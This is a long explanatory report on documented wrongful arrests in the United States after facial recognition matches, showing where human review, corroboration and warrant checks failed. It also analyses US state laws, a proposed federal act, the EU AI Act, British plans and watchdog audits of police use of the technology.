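Lawyers and reporters have found at least 17 apparently innocent people whom US police arrested after a facial recognition match. In the best-documented cases, several checks failed or never took place. Much of the detail comes from the arrested people's lawsuits, and courts have not yet tested most of it.

### A trained examiner in Michigan

Of the known wrongful arrests based on facial recognition, Robert Williams's involved the most expert reviewer. A camera had recorded a man stealing watches from a shop, and Detroit police sent the image to the state. Jennifer Coulson, a trained image examiner, picked Williams from the 243 candidates the software returned.

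She compared the faces feature by feature, as examiners learn to do. In a 2023 deposition quoted in The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), she said she "loved" the pattern of his facial hair, and also mentioned the thickness of his lips and cheeks. Many men share these features, and a man can change his facial hair in a week. The Post does not quote her mentioning a mole, a scar or a detail of the ear. State procedure around that time required another examiner to review every lead, so a second trained person may well have made the same mistake.

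Detroit police then relied on a photo lineup shown to someone who had not seen the theft. They arrested Williams in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. Michigan State Police would not discuss the error with The Washington Post but said it relies on investigators to corroborate its leads. Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit for $300,000 in 2024. The examiner could assume that detectives would check her work, but they probably trusted it because she was an expert.

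### A detective working alone in St Louis

Judging by the Post's account, no expert was involved in Christopher Gatlin's case. Two men had beaten a security guard on a train platform near St Louis. Months later a transit police detective, Matthew Shute, ran a search himself using a blurry still of one attacker, with a hood and surgical mask hiding part of his face. According to its manual, the system needs high-quality images. The software returned several people, and Shute built a case against Gatlin, who had no apparent connection to the scene.

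The only other evidence came from the guard, who had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. Body-camera video from August 2021 shows him putting Gatlin's photograph aside and pointing to another man. A second detective urged him to imagine both men in a stocking cap, and the guard then chose Gatlin.

Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. In February 2024 a judge watched the video and barred the identification from court. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month, and Gatlin sued in January 2025. St Louis County police say they train officers to find independent evidence and require a supervisor to review such cases.

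Gatlin thinks he was at home with his family during the attack, but police first approached him eight months later, and he could not prove it.

### The photograph on a fake ID in Fargo

Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, went to jail after a facial recognition search that used the photograph on a fake ID, not a picture of the offender. A woman had used the ID to defraud several banks around Fargo, North Dakota, in spring 2025. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph through Clearview, which returned a picture of Lipps from social media, according to the lawsuit described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

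Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted that his detectives wrongly assumed West Fargo had searched with the banks' security footage as well as the picture on a fake ID (MPR News, *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026). A fraudster can put anyone's picture on a fake ID, so even if the picture was of Lipps and the match was correct, it would not have shown who was in the bank.

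Fargo police did not at first send the footage to a state intelligence centre, whose staff are trained in facial recognition. Zibolski said they should have, Sottile reports in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes*. When they did, in March 2026, the centre suggested other possible suspects. Lipps alleges that the woman in the footage had a different build, facial features and tattoos.

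Police also said they had taken investigative steps "independent of AI", but it is unclear what those steps were. West Fargo police, who had the same match, told MPR News they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone. Bank records eventually showed that Lipps was in Tennessee at the time of the frauds.

She spent about 163 days in custody, or a little over five months, according to the police timeline published by Coen (2026) in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*. Officers arrested her on 14 July 2025. She reached the North Dakota jail 108 days later, on 30 October, and left on 23 or 24 December. Some news reports say she spent five months in jail, and others say six.

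The match may not account for all of that time. According to Lipps's own complaint, Tennessee held her while it dealt with alleged probation violations in an unrelated case. In North Dakota, she could not pay a $100,000 bond. Fargo police say they did not know she was in custody until 5 December, but her lawyers told Sottile they had seen an email that informed North Dakota law enforcement on the day of the arrest. A detective interviewed her on 19 December, and four days later the authorities agreed to drop the charges.

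Zibolski first defended the case by noting that a prosecutor and a judge had both approved the warrant. Both relied largely on what the police had sent them, so their approval was a weak check on the match. On 24 March 2026 he admitted errors and apologised for the damage to public trust, but did not apologise to Lipps. Fargo police no longer use other departments' facial recognition results, except those from state and federal agencies. In A&E Crime + Investigation's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026), his interim successor said that the investigation "could have been more complete" and that prosecutors could still refile the charges.

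Lipps sued the city and a detective for $10 million in September 2026. The city has denied her allegations and asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026).

### Two arrests in the Jacksonville area

Florida police accused Robert Dillon of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach in November 2023. In its complaint on his behalf, the ACLU alleges that the probe was a picture an officer took with his phone of a computer screen showing the security footage. The face of the man in the footage was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The original video file was available, so police could easily have got a better probe.

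Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran or oversaw the search. The ACLU believes nobody reviewed his result. Walters reported a "93% match on facial features" to the investigator in Jacksonville Beach, Scott O'Connell, allegedly without a warning or any mention of other candidates. O'Connell could easily have mistaken this for a 93% chance that Dillon was the man.

O'Connell looked at the two pictures himself and phoned Dillon to say he was "convinced". Dillon replied that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Reviewers should look for features like this, but the ACLU says O'Connell never checked the footage for it.

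Two months after the incident, another officer showed the restaurant's manager a photo lineup, and she said she was 100% sure that Dillon was the man. But she had also told O'Connell that the man was a regular customer, and Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, so one of her statements was almost certainly wrong. Police never showed the girl any photographs. They also did not ask McDonald's for its mobile ordering records, according to the ACLU, although the man appeared to have ordered online or through an app.

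The warrant application included the 93% figure and the manager's choice. It left out her remark about a regular customer, the distance to Dillon's home, his denial, and a number-plate camera search that found no trace of his vehicles, so the judge who signed it had little chance of noticing the contradiction. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024 and held him overnight. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days after the arrest.

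Each agency has placed responsibility elsewhere. Jacksonville Beach police said prosecutors decide whether to pursue a warrant, and later told Jacksonville Today (2026) that, on their lawyer's advice, they would not comment on the lawsuit. The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would probably kick an officer "out of my office" for offering him a match as probable cause. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs a face database used across Florida, said the Jacksonville Beach officer had been wrong to rely on it. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) named the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant, but the amended version of July 2026 names only the city, O'Connell, Walters and Waters.

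Waters's own office made the second arrest. It was investigating a stolen vehicle and had video from a supermarket. Prosecutors told Action News Jax that an 85% match and two eyewitness identifications gave police probable cause to arrest Jalil Richardson, who lived in Charlotte, North Carolina. Police had not relied on the match alone, so the sheriff's rule would not have prevented the arrest. But the ACLU says police used a tainted photo lineup. If so, the witnesses may have chosen the same lookalike that the software matched.

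Richardson says nobody checked whether he had been in Florida. Gizmodo reports that one of the two Florida men had work timesheets to support his account. Richardson spent nearly three months in jail according to the ACLU, or more than 50 days according to Action News Jax. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026.

### Matches from outside the usual system

In 2025, the New York Police Department's specialist facial recognition unit, FIS, searched for a man suspected of public lewdness and reported no match. A few hours later, the detective recorded a "possible FIS match", but it had come from another part of the department, the Special Activities Unit, according to *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025) by The Legal Aid Society, which provides public defenders. Police arrested Trevis Williams after what Legal Aid calls a suggestive identification procedure. Yu and Wessler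 of the ACLU write that Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect.

Legal Aid doesn't know how the second unit found Williams. It suspects that the unit sometimes searches photographs held by a regional anti-drug programme, which the specialists may not normally use. If so, the specialists may never have seen his face. Their failure to find a match was still a reason to be more sceptical of the next candidate match, because a larger gallery contains more lookalikes. In August 2025, Legal Aid asked the police department's inspector general to investigate.

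The letter also describes a case in which a fire marshal ran a search for a police detective. The judge said the fire department had done "what the NYPD could not". Even if a police department has careful reviewers and strict limits on its gallery, a detective can avoid both by asking someone outside the department to run the search.

In September 2023, a Reno police officer arrested Jason Killinger on a facial recognition match from a private security system. Police did not control the system's gallery, its threshold or who reviewed the result, and the officer has since admitted that he had no corroboration. Killinger sued, and *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the department's liability depended on how it trained its officers.

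Kimberlee Williams's case shows how information about the source of a match can be lost as the match passes between organisations. After a woman made fraudulent withdrawals at bank branches in Maryland, an investigator at the bank's headquarters sent her picture to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a search and replied with Williams's name. The bank told police in one county that the name came from facial recognition, but not who had searched or how. It told police in two other counties only that the woman had been "recognized" as a suspect in the first case.

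Detectives compared the photographs and thought they looked alike. Three police forces appeared to suspect Williams, all because of one search by an unknown person. Williams lived in Oklahoma, and her social media posts placed her there at the time. She spent six months in jail after her arrest in June 2021. In April 2026, the ACLU wrote to the three departments seeking accountability and policy changes.

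### The Washington Post's review

The Post's reporters identified 75 police departments that used facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. Records from 17 of those departments lacked enough detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Of the other 23 departments, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most of these cases, the officers broke their department's rules.

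Nearly two-thirds of the departments with usable records had therefore made at least one such arrest, but this doesn't show what share of their arrests were of this kind. The 23 were also not a random sample, since they kept detailed records and agreed to share them. Departments that keep poor records might well do worse.

Police can arrest the right person even without independent evidence. The Post found four arrests made without such evidence in Florence, Kentucky. One person pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still open. The local prosecutor said officers should be able to "use common sense" when they identify suspects.

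The review also identified eight wrongful arrests, two of them previously unreported. Those two were the arrests of Gatlin and of Jason Vernau, whom Miami police held for three days in 2024 over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. The software had correctly identified Vernau in the bank's footage, but the bank's investigator had sent police the wrong clip, which showed him cashing a genuine cheque for $1,500. Checking the time of the transaction would have exposed the mistake, which even a perfect face comparison would have missed. Miami police said they had opened an internal investigation.

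### Where the checks failed

The ACLU counts 15 wrongful arrests. Its figure appears to leave out Vernau and Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose Kentucky lawsuit a judge allowed to proceed in November 2026. With them, the total is 17. The table sorts these cases by who first compared the faces.

| First comparison | Number | People arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Trained examiner | 1 | Robert Williams |
| Apparently a lone reviewer | 4 | Dillon, Gatlin, Lipps, Randal Quran Reid |
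| The match was correct | 1 | Vernau |
| Cannot be classified | 11 | Beau Burgess, Killinger, Javier Lorenzano-Nunez, Michael Oliver, Osorio, Nijeer Parks, Richardson, Alonzo Sawyer, Kimberlee Williams, Trevis Williams, Porcha Woodruff |

Some of these placements are judgement calls. Lipps is in the second row because nobody seems to have made an independent comparison, even though two departments handled the match. Police arrested Reid in Georgia for crimes in Louisiana. He told Fortune (2023) that a Louisiana sheriff's detective had used the software, but it is less certain that the detective worked alone.

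The table can't show whether lone reviewers cause more wrongful arrests than trained examiners, because 11 of the 17 cases are unclassified. Several of the 11 may have passed through a specialist unit. Even if every case were classified, the comparison would also require the number of searches each kind of reviewer handled.

The later steps are better documented, and a case can fail at more than one of them:

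| Step | What went wrong | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Probe image | It was poor, or did not show the offender | At least 5 |
| Support for the match | A witness picked the suspect from a lineup | At least 8 |
| Support for the match | An officer's own look at the photographs was the main confirmation | At least 3 |
| Contrary evidence | Police missed or ignored something that pointed away from the suspect | At least 11 |

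The probe images in the Gatlin and Dillon cases were reportedly too poor for a reliable comparison. Those in the Lipps and Vernau cases may have been clear, but they did not show the person who committed the crime. Better software would help only with poor image quality. In the Parks case, police searched with a copy of a driving licence left at the scene, so they had to consider both problems.

Officers needed no technical knowledge to understand most of the contrary evidence. Oliver had tattoos covering his arms, while the man in the footage had none there, and Woodruff was eight months pregnant. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that pointed to another man. At least six of the 17 lived in another state or hundreds of miles from the crime.

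Sawyer's case shows that even someone who knows the suspect may not be an independent witness. Maryland police asked his probation officer to confirm that Sawyer was the man who had attacked a bus driver, and the officer did. According to the Post, police had pressured the officer. Sawyer's wife drove 90 miles to confront him, and he then withdrew the identification.

### What a count of wrongful arrests can show

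Police and their supporters argue that these mistakes are rare compared with the number of useful searches. Yu and Wessler recall that when Robert Williams sued in 2021, supporters called his arrest unfortunate but isolated. Police credit the technology with helping to solve many difficult cases, including the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Federal officers also gathered phone location data and social media posts in that investigation, which led to more than 1,200 convictions.

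The ACLU replies that the same failures have kept happening, and that most wrongful arrests probably remain hidden. Police and prosecutors seldom disclose that they used facial recognition, so defendants may not know that a search contributed to their arrest. When the Post published its review, only seven states explicitly required disclosure by law. The complaint against Gatlin stated only that he "has been identified".

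Cases also take a long time to become public. For the 12 arrests for which the ACLU's complaint gives the dates of both arrest and publicity, the median gap was about ten months. Gatlin's case took more than three years and Kimberlee Williams's nearly five. The count for 2025 and 2026 is therefore almost certainly incomplete.

The known cases are probably not typical either. A suspect who was 300 miles away can prove it much more easily than one who was at home two streets from the crime. An innocent local man with no alibi might plead guilty to get out of jail, and would then not appear on any list of wrongful arrests. Willie Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested over a $50 drug sale in 2015, always maintained that the match was false, but he is not on the ACLU's list. Alibi checks may therefore expose false matches less often than the known cases suggest.

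No one knows how often arrests that follow a facial recognition match are wrongful in the United States, because no figures exist for how many people police arrest after a match or how many of them are innocent. The 17 known cases are compatible with very different rates. Suppose police had made 20,000 such arrests. If the known cases were the only wrongful arrests, the rate would be about one in 1,200. If only one wrongful arrest in 50 came to light, there would be 850, or about one in 24.

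The number of searches is a poor basis for estimating the rate of wrongful arrests, because most searches put nobody at risk of arrest. But it allows a rough estimate in Detroit, one of the few cities with published figures. Police there ran 273 searches in 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined, and at least one led to a wrongful arrest, Woodruff's. One case is too few for a reliable rate, and Detroit may have attracted unusual scrutiny, but the figures make it hard to assume that the true rate is negligible.

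The benefits are just as poorly counted. Nobody publishes how often a search leads police to the right person when they would otherwise have failed, or clears an existing suspect. Witnesses also make mistakes, and the National Registry of Exonerations lists 986 exonerations in the United States since 1989 that involved a mistaken witness, more than a quarter of the total. Facial recognition might reduce wrongful arrests if it replaced weak witness evidence. In at least eight of the known cases, however, police used the two together, and the witness repeated the software's mistake.

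Seven of the eight people in the Post's review were Black. This fits the evidence that some software makes more false matches for Black people, but it could also reflect whom police search for or whose photographs are in the gallery. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing the race of everyone police searched for and arrested after a match, including those they identified correctly.

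## Legal duties to check matches, and what audits found

The Washington Post found arrests made without independent evidence, and in most of them officers had broken their own department's rules. A department can overlook breaches of rules it wrote itself. If a legislature wrote the rules, a court may exclude evidence or award damages, and an outside body may have the right to see the records. Few legislatures have passed such laws, and those laws tend to regulate what police do with a match more closely than how anyone compares the faces.

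### Four American state laws

Washington, Utah, Virginia and Maryland have each made some form of check compulsory.

| State law | Who is bound | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Washington (2020), chapter 43.386 of the Revised Code | State and local agencies | Training for operators; review of decisions with serious legal effects by a trained person who can change them; evidence besides the match for probable cause |
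| Utah (2021), chapter 77-23e of the Utah Code | The state's Department of Public Safety and agencies that ask it to search | Comparison by a trained employee, then a second opinion from a trained colleague or a supervisor |
| Virginia (2022), sections 15.2-1723.2 and 52-4.5 of the Code | Local and state police | A written policy that covers training and a second examiner; no use of a match in an affidavit to establish probable cause |
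| Maryland (2024), Criminal Procedure Article, title 2 | State and local police | Training for users; independent evidence besides the match for probable cause; searches only for listed crimes, most of them serious |

Utah's law comes closest to the kind of check that the experiments support, because it requires a second person to look at the faces before the result goes out. But that person knows what the first employee concluded, because the first employee asks for a second opinion only after finding a probable match.

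Virginia's statute says the state's model policy must include a procedure for a second examiner to confirm the first examiner's finding, but Bristol's order asks for this only "when feasible".

Virginia and Maryland law differ on whether a match can count towards probable cause at all, the question that divided the federal advisory subcommittee. Maryland lets police combine a match with other evidence, while Virginia bars its use as grounds for a warrant. Virginia's rule stops officers from presenting a match as proof, but it could also leave the judge unaware of how police came to suspect the person, which was one of the problems in the Kentucky case. If Virginia's courts read the ban as covering only matches offered as grounds for the warrant, an officer could mention the search in the affidavit and state that the application does not rely on it.

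The consequences of a breach also differ by state. A Virginia operator who breaks the policy commits a misdemeanour. In Washington and Maryland, a breach is more likely to matter in court, where a defence lawyer can argue that an arrest based on the match alone lacked probable cause. In Utah, a missing second opinion is harder to challenge because the defendant must first find out that it is missing. State laws like these generally do not bind federal agents, so an immigration officer who scans someone's face in Seattle need not follow Washington's law.

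### The proposed federal act

The *Facial Recognition Act of 2025* would set a minimum national standard binding federal, state and local police. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill in the US Congress in July 2025, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Police would normally need a court order before searching a database of identified people. A prosecutor would have to show probable cause that the unknown person had committed a serious violent felony, such as murder, kidnapping or robbery, and explain why other ways of identifying the person had failed or were unlikely to work. The order would cover only the images it listed and last no more than seven days. In an emergency, police could search first, but the prosecutor would have to apply within 12 hours, and police would have to destroy the results if they did not get the order. Police could also search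 without an order to identify someone who had died or whom they had lawfully arrested.

The limit to violent crime would have prevented some of the known wrongful arrests, regardless of how carefully anyone compared the faces. Robert Williams became a suspect after a shop theft and Angela Lipps after a series of bank frauds, and neither crime is on the list. The limit would not have helped Porcha Woodruff, whom police suspected of robbery and carjacking. It would also prevent searches that correctly identify thieves.

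Under the bill, police could not use a match as the sole basis for probable cause. The bill also directs officers to "examine results with care", but it does not require a trained reviewer or a second reviewer. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, study and develop training standards for people who review search results.

A less noticeable clause, which might do more to improve manual review, would require an independent body to test each system every year as police use it and measure how human reviewers affect its accuracy. No police agency appears to publish such a figure now.

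The penalties are much heavier than those in most police policies:

- Courts would exclude the results of an unlawful search and evidence derived from them.
- A person whom police unlawfully identified, or tried to identify, could sue for $50,000 or more per violation.
- A state or local government that substantially failed to comply would lose 15% of a federal policing grant the following year.
- An agency would have to stop using facial recognition if its annual audit found a violation, tell the public, and wait until it had corrected every violation before starting again.

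Damages might be hard to win, because an officer who relied in good faith on a warrant or court order would have a complete defence. Police had warrants for Lipps and for Robert Dillon in Florida, so both people might have had to show that the officers acted in bad faith, perhaps by leaving important facts out of the warrant applications.

The suspension rule has the opposite problem, because it could shut down a careful agency over one mistake. If officers broke a rule in one search in 10,000, an agency that runs 26,000 searches a year would have about a 93% chance of at least one violation that year (1 − 0.9999²⁶⁰⁰⁰). Agencies supply the data for these audits, so a rule this strict would give them a reason to keep poor records. A rule that based suspension on how serious or frequent the violations were would be easier to enforce honestly.

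The bill would also give anyone arrested after a search a copy of the probe image, any changes to it and the full candidate list in rank order. With that list, Christopher Gatlin's lawyer in the St Louis case would have known at once that the software had also suggested other people.

### The European Union's two-person rule

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) is clearer than any of these American laws in requiring a second person to check a match. For remote biometric identification, which includes searches of recorded images, nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

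But the two-person rule does not apply to police, border or asylum authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception covers the organisations whose mistakes most easily lead to an arrest. Police would still have to follow the rule in a country where no such law applies. The requirement to check "separately" also doesn't necessarily prevent the second person from knowing the first one's conclusion when making their own comparison.

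Article 26 still bars police who are not bound by the two-person rule from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a facial recognition result. In practice, this is close to the American rule on corroboration.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Penalties for breaches will vary by country, because the Act lets each member state decide to what extent to fine its own public authorities.

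### The British plan

Britain has no statute specifically about police facial recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, promises one, along with an independent watchdog and a statutory code of practice that every force must follow. Forces could use only technology that had passed rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) responds to a consultation that closed in February. It extends the framework to other public bodies and says the watchdog will take over and expand existing oversight roles.

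If a force failed to comply, the watchdog could "in extreme cases" seek an injunction to stop it from using the technology. This might work against a chief constable who refused to follow the code, but it is poorly suited to dealing with one detective who skipped an alibi check. The announcement offers nothing new to the person that detective arrests, who would have to rely on existing law.

The announcement is mostly about live facial recognition. It says police should use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be in an area, a test that makes little sense when searching for a match to a CCTV still. Its examples are also of live use, including the cameras in Croydon that led to 173 arrests in six months. It does not mention second reviewers or corroboration, although the code could cover both.

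William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, supports the plan but says it lacks detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks which safeguards will be in the law itself and which only in the code, and whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise. He also wants more detail on its audit powers. Some answers should come with the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet introduced in Parliament when he wrote.

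### What a log has to contain

An auditor arrives months after an arrest and has to work out who knew what, and when. Memory is a poor guide by then, especially if the case has gone wrong. The records need to cover the search, the review and the arrest:

| Stage | What to record | What an auditor can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Search | User, time, case number and reason | Whether a trained person searched for a permitted purpose |
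| Search | Original probe image, any edits, gallery, software version and threshold | Whether the image was suitable and the settings were correct |
| Review | Full candidate list, with ranks and scores | How many other people looked similar |
| Review | Each reviewer's conclusion, reasons and times | Whether the second comparison was independent |
| Lead | The exact message and who received it | Whether the investigator saw a warning |
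| Arrest | Every other piece of evidence and the date police obtained it | Whether police had probable cause without the match |
| Outcome | Charge, dismissal or proof of a mistake | Which reviewers and procedures produced errors |

Recorded times are particularly useful because they can reveal problems that a file would otherwise hide. In an invented burglary case, the file shows a search, two reviewers who agree, phone records that place the suspect near the house, and an arrest. The log shows that the second reviewer opened the images and agreed with the first within 40 seconds, so the second reviewer almost certainly did not compare the faces feature by feature. It also shows that police asked for the phone records the day after the arrest, so those records could not have justified it.

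Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires a system of this kind to log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the images that produced a match and the people who verified it. These entries do not include the rejected candidates, the reviewers' reasons or the evidence police had when they made an arrest.

Britain has recently moved in the other direction. The Data (Use and Access) Act removed the duty on police to record their justification for consulting or disclosing personal data, but they must still log the date and time and, as far as possible, who did it. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* overstates the change when it says the Act removed the requirement to keep logs, which the group wants restored. An officer who searches for an improper reason is unlikely to record it, but a recorded justification is still useful because an auditor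 can compare a false reason with the case file. Auditors can do much less when no reason is recorded.

It is also better for an auditor to start with the software's log than with the department's request forms, because the forms miss every search for which nobody filled one in. The auditor can then look for the form that belongs to each logged search. A second sample should start with arrests and work backwards, because that is the only way to find a match that came from a bank, another agency or a detective's personal account.

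### Missing supervisor checks in New York

New York City's Department of Investigation, an independent watchdog over city agencies, published its review of the police department's facial recognition policy on 17 November 2026. The review found that the police largely complied with the city's surveillance transparency law but had gaps in training, oversight and record-keeping, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. Both findings can be true because the law requires the department to publish a policy, which it can do without following that policy.

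Supervisors did not check about 8,700 of 26,000 searches, or a third, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026). The headline of CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) describes all 26,000 as "unchecked", which the company's own figures contradict.

The harm from the missing checks depends on how many of the 8,700 searches produced a lead. A search that finds no possible match puts nobody under suspicion, so a missing check on it does little harm. If one in ten produced a lead, about 870 people became leads without the supervisor's approval. The city could estimate the actual share to within about five percentage points by examining a random sample of 400 searches, without reviewing all 8,700.

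How much the missing signatures matter also depends on whether supervisors look at the faces themselves. Under New York's written procedure, other investigators compare the faces before the supervisor sees the result. If the supervisor then only signs the form, a missing signature matters much less than a missing peer review would. But if the supervisor also looks at the faces, police lost one of their chances to catch a mistake in each of those 8,700 searches.

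Lack of staff does not seem a good excuse. At ten minutes each, checking the 8,700 searches would take about 1,450 hours, less than a year's work for one full-time supervisor.

The supervisor's check would probably not have protected Trevis Williams, whose case The Legal Aid Society had asked the inspector general to investigate. The match came from outside the specialist unit, so an auditor who examined only that unit's searches would have found a correct negative result. Police held Williams for two days, and his lawyer told The Chief that prosecutors continued the case after hearing of evidence that he was nowhere near the scene.

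Legal Aid also told the newspaper that it had seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in five years. Most are not among the 17 known cases described earlier, nearly all of which happened outside New York. This supports the suspicion that many cases never become widely known, although Legal Aid represents defendants, so its count is not independent.

The police department said only that it was reviewing the report. Nadia Shihata, who heads the Department of Investigation, said the police had room to strengthen transparency and control. Legal Aid said the findings confirmed that the police disregard constitutional protections.

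### Inspections and audits in Britain

In December 2025, the Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's findings of bias. In response, it asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, to work with the Forensic Science Regulator to examine how forces used retrospective facial recognition. The inspectors reported in November 2026 on police forces and the National Crime Agency.

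Auditors found that some investigators using retrospective facial recognition (RFR) "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", which is the most basic rule in the British procedure. Others did not always make enough enquiries to corroborate a possible match before acting on it. Bot Mutiny reports that in a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate investigative action.

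Even if officers rarely act too hastily on a possible match, many people could be affected. If 74% of the year's 291,341 searches returned a possible match, about 216,000 did. If officers acted too hastily on one in 1,000 of those, they would have done so about 216 times that year. The true rate could be much lower, since many possible matches go no further than the operator who looks at them.

The inspectors also found that police did not always log their use of the technology, according to CaraComp. This makes the other findings harder to interpret, because if the unlogged searches were also the most careless, the case files would make police practice look better than it is.

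Pete Fussey, a professor who used to advise police on facial recognition, told the Guardian that British law already requires meaningful human scrutiny of these systems. If so, the investigators who accepted the software's suggestions without further checks may have broken the law as well as police guidance. The inspectors said there is no comprehensive statutory framework, which makes it harder for forces to understand their legal basis for searching and the safeguards they need. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said he was pleased that the inspectors had recognised the technology's "exciting possibilities".

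The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, reached similar conclusions. Its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) describes audits of two forces. The auditors examined retrospective searches at Leicestershire Police and live facial recognition at Essex Police, which had already paused its use of the technology after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias.

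The regulator's wider report followed in August and found that forces met the expected standards in some areas but that "compliance remains inconsistent overall" (Local Government Lawyer, *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*). The regulator told forces to improve senior oversight and training, make sure staff understood their responsibilities, keep clear records of the personal information they used, and obtain images for retrospective searches from appropriate sources. It has since urged them to follow its recommendations (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*).

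Two bodies with different jobs found problems with training and records in the same year, so it is unlikely that either had merely come across a few bad examples. But data protection auditors check whether a force handles personal information lawfully, so a force with perfect records could pass an audit even if its reviewers regularly chose the wrong face.

The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*, written with Scotland's police inspectorate, concluded that the use of facial recognition by police in Scotland was lawful and ethical. But a "sizeable portion" of the custody images taken between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*.

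The review also recommended that Police Scotland write a dedicated policy for these searches. The commissioner, Brian Plastow, had already recommended this once. The review's four recommendations are not binding, and Police Scotland said it would consider them.

Police have been even worse at following old recommendations about deleting photographs. In 2012, the High Court ruled against police keeping custody images they should have deleted. According to the Scottish review, as reported by Computer Weekly, the Police National Database still held hundreds of thousands of them. Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner for England and Wales, had estimated in 2023 that there were probably several million. HMICFRS found in 2026 that forces were still keeping images too long.

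This is a privacy problem, but it also makes searches less accurate, because a larger gallery produces more false candidates. If three million of the database's roughly 19 million custody images should not be there, deleting them would reduce the expected number of false candidates by about 16%. People whose only images in the database were ones police had no right to keep would also no longer be at risk of a false match there.

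### Whether procedure protects people from a biased algorithm

The Home Office's confidence in manual safeguards now looks misplaced. It said in its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* (December 2025) that police trusted their existing training and working practices to "protect the public from the identified bias". Within a year, inspectors had found investigators who did not know the basic rule about what a match means, and the data protection regulator had told forces to improve their training.

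The statement was ambitious even before the inspections, because reviewers who are equally accurate with every group leave the software's disparities in place. Later checks would remove those disparities only if they were far stricter for the groups with more false candidates, and nobody has shown that British reviewers or investigators apply stricter checks to those groups.

The best argument for the Home Office's position is that if every investigator insisted on strong independent evidence, a false candidate would rarely lead to an arrest, and the remaining difference between groups would affect few people. But inspectors found that some officers skipped this step. Even if every officer followed it, police might still come to an innocent person's door to ask where they were on a particular night.

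The inspections do not prove that the bias has led to more wrongful arrests of Black or Asian people. Inspectors would need to compare outcomes by ethnicity from the candidate list to the arrest, including for people police ruled out, and missing records make this very difficult. The Home Office had given the data protection regulator, the ICO, little time to look into the bias. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said her office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

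Better software would reduce the burden on these checks, and the Home Office says forces can begin to use a new algorithm for retrospective searches in 2027. It describes the algorithm as "without bias", which is a stronger claim than the earlier finding of no statistically significant difference at some settings, because a test with too few people can miss a real difference. An algorithm that is accurate overall can also make far more errors for some groups than others. CaraComp relays a finding that the top-performing system in March 2025 wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. Until forces replace the current software, the people it wrongly selects will depend on reviewers and investigators to notice the error.
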